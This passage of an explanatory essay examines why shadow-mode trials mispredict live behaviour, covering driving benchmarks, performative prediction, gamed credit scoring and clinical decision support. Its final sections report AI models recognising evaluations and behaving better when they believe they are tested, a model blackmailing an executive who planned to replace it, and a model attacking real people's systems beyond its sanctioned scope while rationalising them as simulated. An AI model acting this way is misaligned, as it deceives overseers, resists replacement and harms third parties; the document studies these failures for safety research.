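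Path distance was a much worse predictor. For seven systems with a published path distance and a closed-loop score, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two. A perfect predictor would give −1, because a smaller distance is better. However, the values they list give a correlation of −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

The rank correlation of 0.90 is unlikely to be luck, since two unrelated rankings of eight systems would agree this closely only about once in 500 times. But by a standard approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and much of the agreement comes from the weakest systems. The rank correlation is 0.60 among the top five systems on NAVSIM, which are the kind an engineer choosing between good candidates would be comparing.

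The closed-loop scores are noisy too. The same system can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are only 2.3 points apart, so a second run could easily reverse their order. Eight systems are too few to tell which measures in the score matter. Wang and colleagues got the same 0.90 using all five of NAVSIM's measures, using three of them, and using just the sum of the drivable-area and progress scores.

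The two scores may also come from different networks. Bench2Drive has its own training set of 2 million simulated frames, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), whereas NAVSIM supplies real recordings. Wang and colleagues tried to match configurations but acknowledge that differences in training data may remain. The correlation is therefore better evidence about designs than about a single finished system, which is what a developer runs in shadow mode.

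Comparing versions of one system may be easier. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, found that closed-loop failures fell steadily as the company trained larger models with more computing power, much as the error on recordings did. This supports using recordings to track progress within one family of models. But both measures improve with more computing power, so the result doesn't show that recordings can pick the better of two versions trained with the same amount of computing power.

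### Why caution looks good on a recording

In NAVSIM's formula, a car that stands still with nothing near it loses only the progress term and scores 7/12, or 0.58. Collisions from behind don't count against the car, so braking for no reason lowers its score little, even if it would have caused one. Delays also don't carry over between scenes, because the next scene starts from the position the human driver had reached.

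In a closed-loop test, a slow car stays behind and may miss a green light, wait through the red one, block a junction and run out of time. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, notes that in replayed drives in general, the log fixes how far the car gets. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its score on recordings rose from 38 to 48, but its driving score fell from 77 to 54.

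Wang and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why SafeDrive fell from third place to fifth. SafeDrive had the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, and they think penalties for slow driving and timeouts caused the drop. Their own data make this doubtful. The scores in the table come from a version of Bench2Drive that, by their description, reports slow driving separately and allows more time. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), both of which beat it in the simulator. It may still have become stuck in traffic, but its published scores don't show that it did.

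In the study, progress on NAVSIM had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision measure had 0.45. The lower correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is less important, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so tiny differences decided their order. Progress scores varied more, from 78.7 to 91.3. One system, SafeDrive, also has a large influence on the correlations, which are 0.89 for progress and 0.67 for collisions without it.

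### A turn that works on the recording

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) examined only turns, collecting 269 of them from three simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes in photorealistic detail. Four published models with near-human NAVSIM scores produced successful plans for 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. When the same models had to drive, they passed 9–68% of the simulated turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the driving test used a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

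In most failures, the car left the road, hit something beside it, stopped or didn't take the turn, without traffic being involved. Gao and colleagues traced many of these failures to small errors in the direction the car was pointing. They tested three models on turns the models normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When the rotation was towards its weaker side, each model failed between a fifth and a third of those turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres made a difference in only 1 of 176 runs.

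They also did the reverse, taking 71 turns that models had failed and rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2 degrees. The models then completed 36 of the turns, compared with 3 when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction. The models could plan the turn, but they often failed to correct a slight error halfway through it. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself.

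Training on such positions helped. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Further training on recordings raised this to 51%, and DAgger, which collects training data while the model drives, raised it to 76%. The finished model passed more turns than any of the four published models in two of the three simulators, but its NAVSIM score of 88.7 was lower than three of theirs. A team selecting models by NAVSIM score would probably not have chosen it.

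### From a ranking to a crash rate

The closed-loop scores are only a proxy for driving on a road, and a model's score can vary widely between simulators. One model in *LaWanle* passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. On average, models passed 64% of turns in simulators where their developers had trained or tested them and 36% in other simulators.

Even good driving can score badly in simulation. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's own path among nuPlan's reactive traffic, it scored 80 out of 100, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifted off the path. nuPlan's reactive cars also use IDM, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. In CARLA, researchers usually set up the traffic by hand, and Yu, Yang and colleagues warn in *DriveE2E* (2025) that such scenes can differ from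 real traffic. Their own scenes are more realistic, but the other vehicles follow recordings and don't react. None of these comparisons tested the planners in real cars. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak link between steering error and driving performance to hold on real roads, but were less sure about the detailed figures.

Ranking planners is also much easier than predicting how often one will crash. If every system in the table crashed ten times as often, their order and the rank correlation would stay the same. NAVSIM's scores can't be read as crash rates on the road, because the benchmark picks difficult scenes and doesn't let the planner correct itself for four seconds. Taken literally, SparseDriveV2's collision score of 98.5 would mean at least one crash in every 67 four-second scenes, or one every four and a half minutes.

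Bench2Drive can't provide the missing rate either. SparseDriveV2, the best of the eight planners, finished 70% of its routes without an infraction. Even a planner that did so on all 220 routes could, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate as high as about one route in 70, and the accidents in Musk's forecast are far rarer than that. The estimate also applies only to routes like those in the simulator.

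## How people and institutions change once a system acts

The simulated drivers in those benchmarks follow fixed rules and never learn about the planner. But real people learn which habits get them a loan, and they may stop checking a machine that has been right for a month. The unchanged-response premise is that they will keep behaving as they did during the silent period.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced performative prediction in 2020. They judge a model $\theta$ by its "performative risk", its average loss $\ell(Z; \theta)$ over cases $Z$ from $D(\theta)$, the data that arise while that model is in use. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a prediction can influence its target in a way that makes the prediction inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

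### A stable model is not always the best one

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to would produce the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right] \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

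On the left the data stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. On the right they change with it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their formulas also fit a hypothetical bank. Half of its applicants are risky and half are safe. At a standard interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. The bank then sets interest rates by predicted risk, and higher rates cause more defaults. The true default rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points a prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

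A model trained on shadow-mode data predicts that 70% of the risky group will default, but once the bank acts on that prediction, 74% do. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the default rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%.

| Model | Prediction for the risky group | Defaults once the bank acts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the silent record | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
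| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest prediction error makes exaggerated predictions. Extreme predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes each applicant's outcome easier to guess. For predictions up to 83%, this reduces error by more than getting the rate wrong adds. However, the risky customers are worse off than they were under the standard rate.

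The silent trial would have forecast an error of 0.210 for the first model, so the model does better live than in the trial, though for an unwelcome reason. The problem is harder to detect with the stable model, because a monitoring team would compare a prediction of 75% with a default rate of 75% and find nothing wrong, even though the bank's own interest rates caused five of those percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats this as a general problem, since predictors can shape the data and still match the outcomes so well that no efficient test can distinguish the predictions from the outcomes.

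Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and they show that it can fail to converge otherwise. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for a stable model converge on the model with the highest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that result from deploying it.

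### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital runs a model in shadow mode, and 300 of the 1,000 patients it flags get worse. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted event, is 30%. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and doctors treat the next 1,000 flagged patients early. Treatment prevents decline in 200 of the 300 who would have got worse, so measured precision falls to 10%.

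The share of cases the model catches also falls. If another 100 patients get worse without an alert in each period, the model caught 300 of 400 cases in the silent trial, or 75%, but appears to catch only 100 of 200, or 50%, after release. The model seems to have deteriorated by both measures, but the scores fell because 200 patients avoided getting worse.

The hospital would also see 10% precision if a software update had broken the model and doctors were ignoring it. It can't tell from the live log which explanation is right, because the log doesn't record how the flagged patients would have done without the alert. Retraining on the new data could make the model worse, since patients with the warning signs now look fairly safe, much as the pneumonia patients with asthma did.

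### Predictions that bring about their own truth

The opposite distortion is more dangerous because the scores look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to relieve symptoms of end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre reserves it for patients with the longest expected survival, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

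Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. Growth rate alone predicts survival with an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises to 0.70. A team that compared this AUC with the one from its silent trial would conclude that the model performs better in real use.

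van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. The old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats patients on one side of a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Whether a change in the AUC is good news then depends on who got treatment before:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
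| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital alert belongs in the top row and the radiotherapy model in the bottom one. The table doesn't include the model's accuracy on past data, so a hospital can't tell from an excellent silent score whether the policy will do harm.

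They also prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the event. If a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated after release, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far, because withdrawing a treatment that doesn't improve survival still spares patients its side effects. That was the centre's reason for changing its policy. But a hospital that expects the calibration it measured in silent mode to hold after release is in effect expecting the model not to change outcomes.

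Nobody knows how often real models cause this kind of harm. The argument rests on proofs and simulations that assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previously uniform policy. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

### Paying people to look like high earners

The patients in both medical examples do nothing to influence the model, but loan applicants might. In Kenya, phone apps decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the experiment. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested what happens when people know that their phone habits count.

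Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid rewards instead. In some weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did, and in others they were paid for one habit, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, if it classified them as high earners, as intelligent, or as having some other characteristic.

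The weeks without incentives served as a silent period. The researchers used data from those weeks to fit a standard scoring rule that predicted each characteristic from at most three habits. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the income rule added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent.

The researchers also built a "strategy-robust" rule, which gives less weight to habits that people can easily change. They had identified these habits during the weeks when they paid people for one habit at a time. For example, the number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during the working day. For income, the robust rule cut the penalty per text to about a quarter of its original size.

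In the final stage, the researchers decided at random who would see the formula. One group knew only what the app was trying to guess. The other also got the formula in plain language and a calculator for trying out different habits. The online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) gives one example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus another 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

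The error in the next table is the typical gap between what people received under a rule and what they should have received, given their real characteristics. It pools all the characteristics the app predicted.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Live, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Live, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

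Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time would have limited the rise to 9.3%. The standard rule was 8 cents better than the robust rule on the unincentivised data, but 51 cents worse once the formula was disclosed. A lender relying only on the unincentivised data would therefore have chosen the standard rule, which performed worse after disclosure.

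While the formula stayed hidden, though, the silent forecast was close to right. Participants knew that money depended on their phone use but couldn't work out how, and they often changed it in the wrong direction. The loss from disclosure also varied by characteristic. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by only 3.5%, well within the noise for a comparison of 75 person-weeks with 90. The pooled figure includes characteristics that are much easier to fake on a phone, such as how many texts a person usually sends.

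Björkegren and colleagues predicted some of the reaction. Using a model of how hard each habit is to change, they predicted that the robust rule's error would be $4.02 once people knew the rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard rule they predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The model ranked the rules correctly but greatly overestimated the gaming. It also needed data from weeks when the app paid people to change their habits, which a silent run can't supply.

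Real lenders don't share their formulas, so 23% may be too high for them. But their customers have longer than a week to learn and more money at stake. The paper recounts a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Lenders usually respond to gaming by retraining. In a simulation with settings chosen to make manipulation matter, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining can lead back to almost the same rule, even though each rule looks good on the latest data. The standard rule had a squared loss of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted to it. The retrained rule's loss rose from 1.9 to about 1,500 after people reacted, and the next rule was almost identical to the original.

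### The same tool, hidden and visible, in Nairobi

A clinician who sees an alert can ignore it, follow it or learn from it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) could observe this directly in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* because the same tool ran for two groups of clinicians at once, visibly for one and silently for the other.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model (GPT-4o) to check a clinician's notes at several points in a visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is advice the clinician may open. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything. Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, and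 Penda logged every alert they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits.

In the first weeks, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. They then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group.

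Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which group each visit came from. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. From March onwards, they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

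Anyone forecasting from the shadow log would have had to assume how many alerts clinicians would heed. Assuming they would heed every alert would have been badly wrong in February and still wrong in April. Nobody could have predicted the later figure from the log, because that figure depended on a management campaign that Penda began only after seeing clinicians ignore good advice.

Clinicians also changed the input the tool received. At the start, the tool's first check was red for at least one part of about 45% of visits. By the end, this share had fallen to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group whose alerts were hidden. The shadow log therefore overestimated how often the tool would interrupt people after a few months of use.

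Korom and colleagues take the fall as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Part of it may instead have come from clinicians learning to write notes that pass the tool's checks. The physicians' ratings suggest that care improved as well, but the physicians also saw only the notes. The evidence from patients is weaker. Eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

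### Too little trust and too much

Penda's first problem was that clinicians underused good advice. The opposite failure is over-reliance, or automation bias. Some arithmetic shows how much the balance between the two matters.

Suppose a silent trial covers 1,000 cases. The tool is right in 900 and the doctors, working without it, are right in 850. Both are right in 770 cases. In 130 only the tool is right, in 80 only the doctor is, and in the last 20 both are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of the 130 in which doctors accept the tool's correction once they can see it, and $b$ the share of the 80 in which they let it talk them out of the right answer. If doctors otherwise decide as before, the number of correct decisions is

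$$770 + 130a + 80(1 - b)$$

Ideal users, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, would get 980 cases right. Doctors who always defer would get 900 right, the same as the tool alone. Doctors who accept 40% of the good corrections and 65% of the bad ones would get 850 right, the same as they got without the tool. In the worst case, doctors would get 770 right. The silent trial provides the numbers 770, 130 and 80, but it can't measure $a$ or $b$, because no doctor saw any advice.

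The Penda study found a positive net result, and its safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. That is reassuring about severe harm, but staff can only report problems they notice, and a clinician who has wrongly accepted a suggestion may not realize it. The campaign also rewarded clinicians for resolving red alerts. This raises $a$, and it could raise $b$, since changing a correct decision also clears an alert.

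### Where to expect large reactions

A developer could fairly reply that many of these effects are small, slow or welcome. The Kenyan rule worked about as well as forecast while its formula was secret. Penda's clinicians reacted by making fewer mistakes. In the toy bank, the model trained on silent data had an error only 6% above the lowest possible. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved.

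Gaming a rule can improve prediction if the people who find the rule easiest to satisfy are the ones it is meant to identify, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study. If organised people repay their loans and also learn more quickly what a lender looks for, borrowers who have learned the rule are more likely to repay.

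So the premise can be nearly true, and some features of a setting help to judge when. One is how high the stakes are, since people won't change their habits for a reward smaller than the trouble it takes. Being able to see the formula made the difference in Kenya, but people sometimes change their behavior without seeing one. The 2020 paper cites a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

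A system with a larger market share gives people more reason to adapt to it, and its actions have a larger effect on the conditions it predicts. Few people would change how they use their phones to suit one small lender, but companies spend many millions of dollars a year adapting their websites to search engines. A navigation app with a handful of users can recommend a quiet side street without filling it, but if half the drivers in a city follow the same app, a road it predicted would be clear may be congested by the time they arrive. A silent test would give the same result in either case, because no driver sees the route.

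People can adapt to a system they encounter repeatedly. Penda's clinicians each handled around 400 visits during the study and had changed how they worked within weeks, whereas a patient who comes to a clinic once has no time to adapt to its software. But an eleven-week study can't show whether clinicians who have relied on such a tool for years still take a full history when it is out of order.

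## Whether the system itself decides differently when its actions have effects

In the examples so far, traffic, borrowers and clinicians changed while the system kept the same policy. The same-decision premise is that the system still keeps that policy once its actions take effect. Engineers can check this on a test bench if the program is fixed. A system that learns from its own results may break the premise within days. The premise is hardest to check for a language model that can infer from its inputs whether its actions are real.

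### Fixed programs

A fixed program can decide differently only if its inputs or computing conditions differ, but even a small difference can change its decision. Suppose driving software spends a tenth of a second refining each plan. In shadow mode, it shares the car's computer with the system that is driving and completes 40 rounds of refinement. Once it has the computer to itself, it completes 60, so the same code can produce a different plan for the same scene.

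Blocked writes can cause larger differences. Suppose an agent opens an issue in a code repository and needs the issue's number for its next step. A blocked write returns no number, so the agent tries twice more and reports a failure, whereas a live agent would have opened one issue and carried on. Engineers can send back an invented number, but the agent may later search for the issue and find nothing. GitHub's disposable copy avoids this problem because writes work there, although no outside user will reply to the issue.

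Engineers can find most of these differences by running the same inputs twice on a test bench, once with the controls connected and once without. If the outputs match on all 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true share of mismatches is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. That is good evidence about single decisions, but it doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect its later inputs.

### Systems that learn from their own results

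Some systems keep learning after release. A customer service program might adjust its policy every night to favour replies that earned a reward, such as the customer not writing again within a day. It gets no such rewards in a silent trial, because no customer reads its replies.

Suppose a discouraging reply earns the reward more often than a helpful one, because people give up. The program chooses the discouraging reply in 1% of cases during the silent trial. After release, each night's learning multiplies the odds of that choice by 1.2, so after $n$ nights

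$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.2^{\,n}$$

The program then discourages 3.5% of customers after a week, 49% after 25 nights and 99% after 50. The forecast from the silent trial was right on the first day. A longer trial wouldn't have improved it, because the program's odds of discouraging a customer don't change until it receives rewards.

The program could learn during the trial from replies that human staff sent, but the rewards would result from the staff's choices. If the staff never discourage anyone, the program can't learn what reward discouraging someone would bring, which is the overlap problem again.

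Freezing the program at release means that the version that acts is the one tested in shadow mode. A team can also treat each update as a new system and run it in shadow mode before letting it act. An agent that keeps notes between tasks needs the same care even if nobody retrains it, because it can start recording what worked only once its actions have effects.

Training on rewards can also change how a model reasons about whoever checks its work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on versions of its reasoning model o3 saved during one part of training. That part used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, to improve the model's abilities. Over its course, the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in an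 alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests.

The model also reasoned more about graders and hidden checks, even in one test where the length of its reasoning barely changed. But its conduct didn't always change. In a test of whether it would give a review board a false copy of its earlier answers, the rate of misconduct was about the same at the end as at the start. These results all come from before release, so they are only indirect evidence of what learning after release would do.

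### When a model can tell the difference

A model can't respond to the difference between shadow mode and live use unless that difference appears in its input. If a hospital sends a language model one patient's notes and records one answer, the text can be identical in both. An agent that works in many steps has more information for telling them apart, because in live use it reads the results of its earlier actions, which shadow mode withholds.

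Even a visible difference matters only if it changes what the model does. Let $q_{\text{silent}}$ be the share of silent cases that the model treats as unreal, and $q_{\text{live}}$ the share of live cases that it treats that way. Let $m_{\text{unreal}}$ and $m_{\text{real}}$ be its failure rates in cases it treats as unreal and as real. If nothing else differs between the phases, then

$$\text{live rate} - \text{silent rate} = (q_{\text{silent}} - q_{\text{live}})(m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{unreal}})$$

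The gap between silent and live failure rates disappears if the model treats the same share of cases as unreal in both phases, or if it behaves the same way whether or not it treats a case as real. Suppose it treats 80% of silent cases and 5% of live ones as unreal, and fails in 1% of the cases it treats as unreal and 4% of those it treats as real. Its failure rate is then 1.6% in the silent phase and 3.85% in the live phase. If the 1% and 4% are swapped, so that the model is more careless when nothing seems to be at stake, the silent rate is 3.4% and the live rate is 1.15%.

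### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Some AI safety researchers argue that no test can be realistic enough to rule out such a gap. They call the problem the safe-to-dangerous shift, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety test has to limit the harm a model can do.
2. A useful deployment has to let the model affect the world, which makes some harm possible.
3. Tests and deployments therefore differ in a way that better scenery cannot remove.
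4. A sufficiently capable model could detect the difference, at least in some cases.
5. A model might have aims that it could serve by behaving well in tests and badly in deployment.
6. Good conduct in tests therefore doesn't rule out bad conduct in deployment.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and shadow mode is an extreme case of the first because it carries out none of the system's actions. But the argument holds only if the difference appears in the model's input before it decides, and it may never appear there. For example, an agent that orders a payment on its last step finishes the same way whether or not the payment goes through.

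A model might also be unsure in both settings. If real deployments often look like tests and tests often look real, a model with something to hide would take a risk by acting on a guess. Defenders of the argument reply that the model wouldn't have to guess every time. It could behave well whenever there was doubt and badly only in the few cases that no tester could have staged. An average accuracy of 55% at telling tests from deployments would then be a poor measure of the danger, which would depend on the clearest cases.

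The most contested premise is that the system pursues the same aim from one situation to the next. Current models may not be that consistent. This is only partly reassuring, since a model with no plan could still behave differently in deployment because the inputs are new to it.

The same problem makes it hard to measure whether a model can tell a test from a real deployment. To check the measurement, developers need examples of the model in a real deployment, but they want the answer before they deploy it. They can build a mock test and a mock deployment and see whether the model can tell them apart, but a capable model could correctly label both as tests.

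One proposal is to have skilled people, instead of the model, try to tell tests from real use. The developers would give trusted experts, helped by AI tools, access to a series of settings, some of them mock tests and others with real access to the internet and the company's computers. If the experts couldn't tell which was which, a model of about their ability probably couldn't either. Language models can pick up clues in text that people miss, so the developers would also train a classifier on labelled transcripts of the experts' sessions to see whether it could tell the settings apart.

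The researchers say the exercise would be expensive, and they don't expect it to work for systems far beyond human ability. People remember earlier sessions and notice how long a reply takes, which makes the comparison with a model inexact but the exercise stricter. The main gap the researchers identify is that the classifier receives only what the experts chose to look at, whereas a model might use subtle clues to decide where to look next. They also say that passing the exercise would not rule out scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues its own aims.

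Sample size is another limit. If experts recognized none of 300 real settings as real, up to 1% of such settings could still be recognizable, at 95% confidence, or up to 10,000 in a million jobs.

### What models write about being tested

Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes while it reasons. In early 2025 it rarely appeared there. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports it in 1–2% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. By late 2026, in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This figure is from December findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, as reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The two tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable,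 but the change is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts something narrower. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached the threshold for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

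The post criticises the system card, the safety report published with the model, for hardly estimating the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the 43% is at best an estimate of $q_{\text{silent}}$, and nobody can forecast live behaviour from it without the other three quantities.

There is a little evidence on $q_{\text{live}}$. OpenAI searched real traffic for reasoning about graders and oversight. It confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These rates come from different models and include only reasoning that the models wrote down and the search caught. If the rates are roughly right, those models seldom treat real work as a test.

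Discarding every test run in which the model mentions a test may not give a reliable estimate of how often it will fail in live use. If the model mentions a test in 430 of 1,000 runs and the other 570 contain 8 failures, the estimate would be 8 in 570, or 1.4%. But the model may have taken those 570 runs as real because they were unusually ordinary and gave it little opportunity to misbehave. It may also have recognised some as tests without writing so. Hobbhahn raises this doubt about results in which 20% of runs show awareness of being tested, asking how far anyone can trust the remaining 80%.

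In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 handled email at a fictional company and read that an executive was going to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

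This is a correlation, because the model reached its own verdict on whether the stakes were real in each run, and no run tested the opposite verdict with everything else the same. The verdict may have changed what the model did, but in runs already heading towards blackmail, the model may also have been more likely to say the stakes were real.

### Statements that don't match conduct

An incident in July 2026 showed that the link between a stated belief and an action can be weak. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while describing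 the people involved as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested whether better information would have stopped the model from submitting the code. They took the summary it was working from just before the submission and made edited versions with added facts suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue from each version, with another program simulating the results of its actions, and separately asked it what continuing would do.

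With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample when the summary contained all 16 facts. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when they answered, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question's wording, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Still, an engineer who asked such a model whether its actions were real and predicted its behavior from the answer would often have been wrong.

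Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument from the model that they judged invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. If they are right, the model can come to believe that someone is simulated because of what it already plans to do, whereas a simple reading of the blackmail figures assumes that the belief comes first.

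A model's context can also be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In a case like this, the model lacks any restraint that depends on believing the stakes are real.

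### Raising and lowering awareness

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause. In work with OpenAI, Apollo Research deleted passages that mentioned being tested from a model's reasoning, then let the model continue. Covert misbehaviour became more common after these deletions, and less common when the researchers inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. Hobbhahn notes that neither change had a complete effect, possibly because deleting the words leaves some of the underlying process intact.

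According to the same talk, Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. A test that these models recognised would have made them look better behaved than they were.

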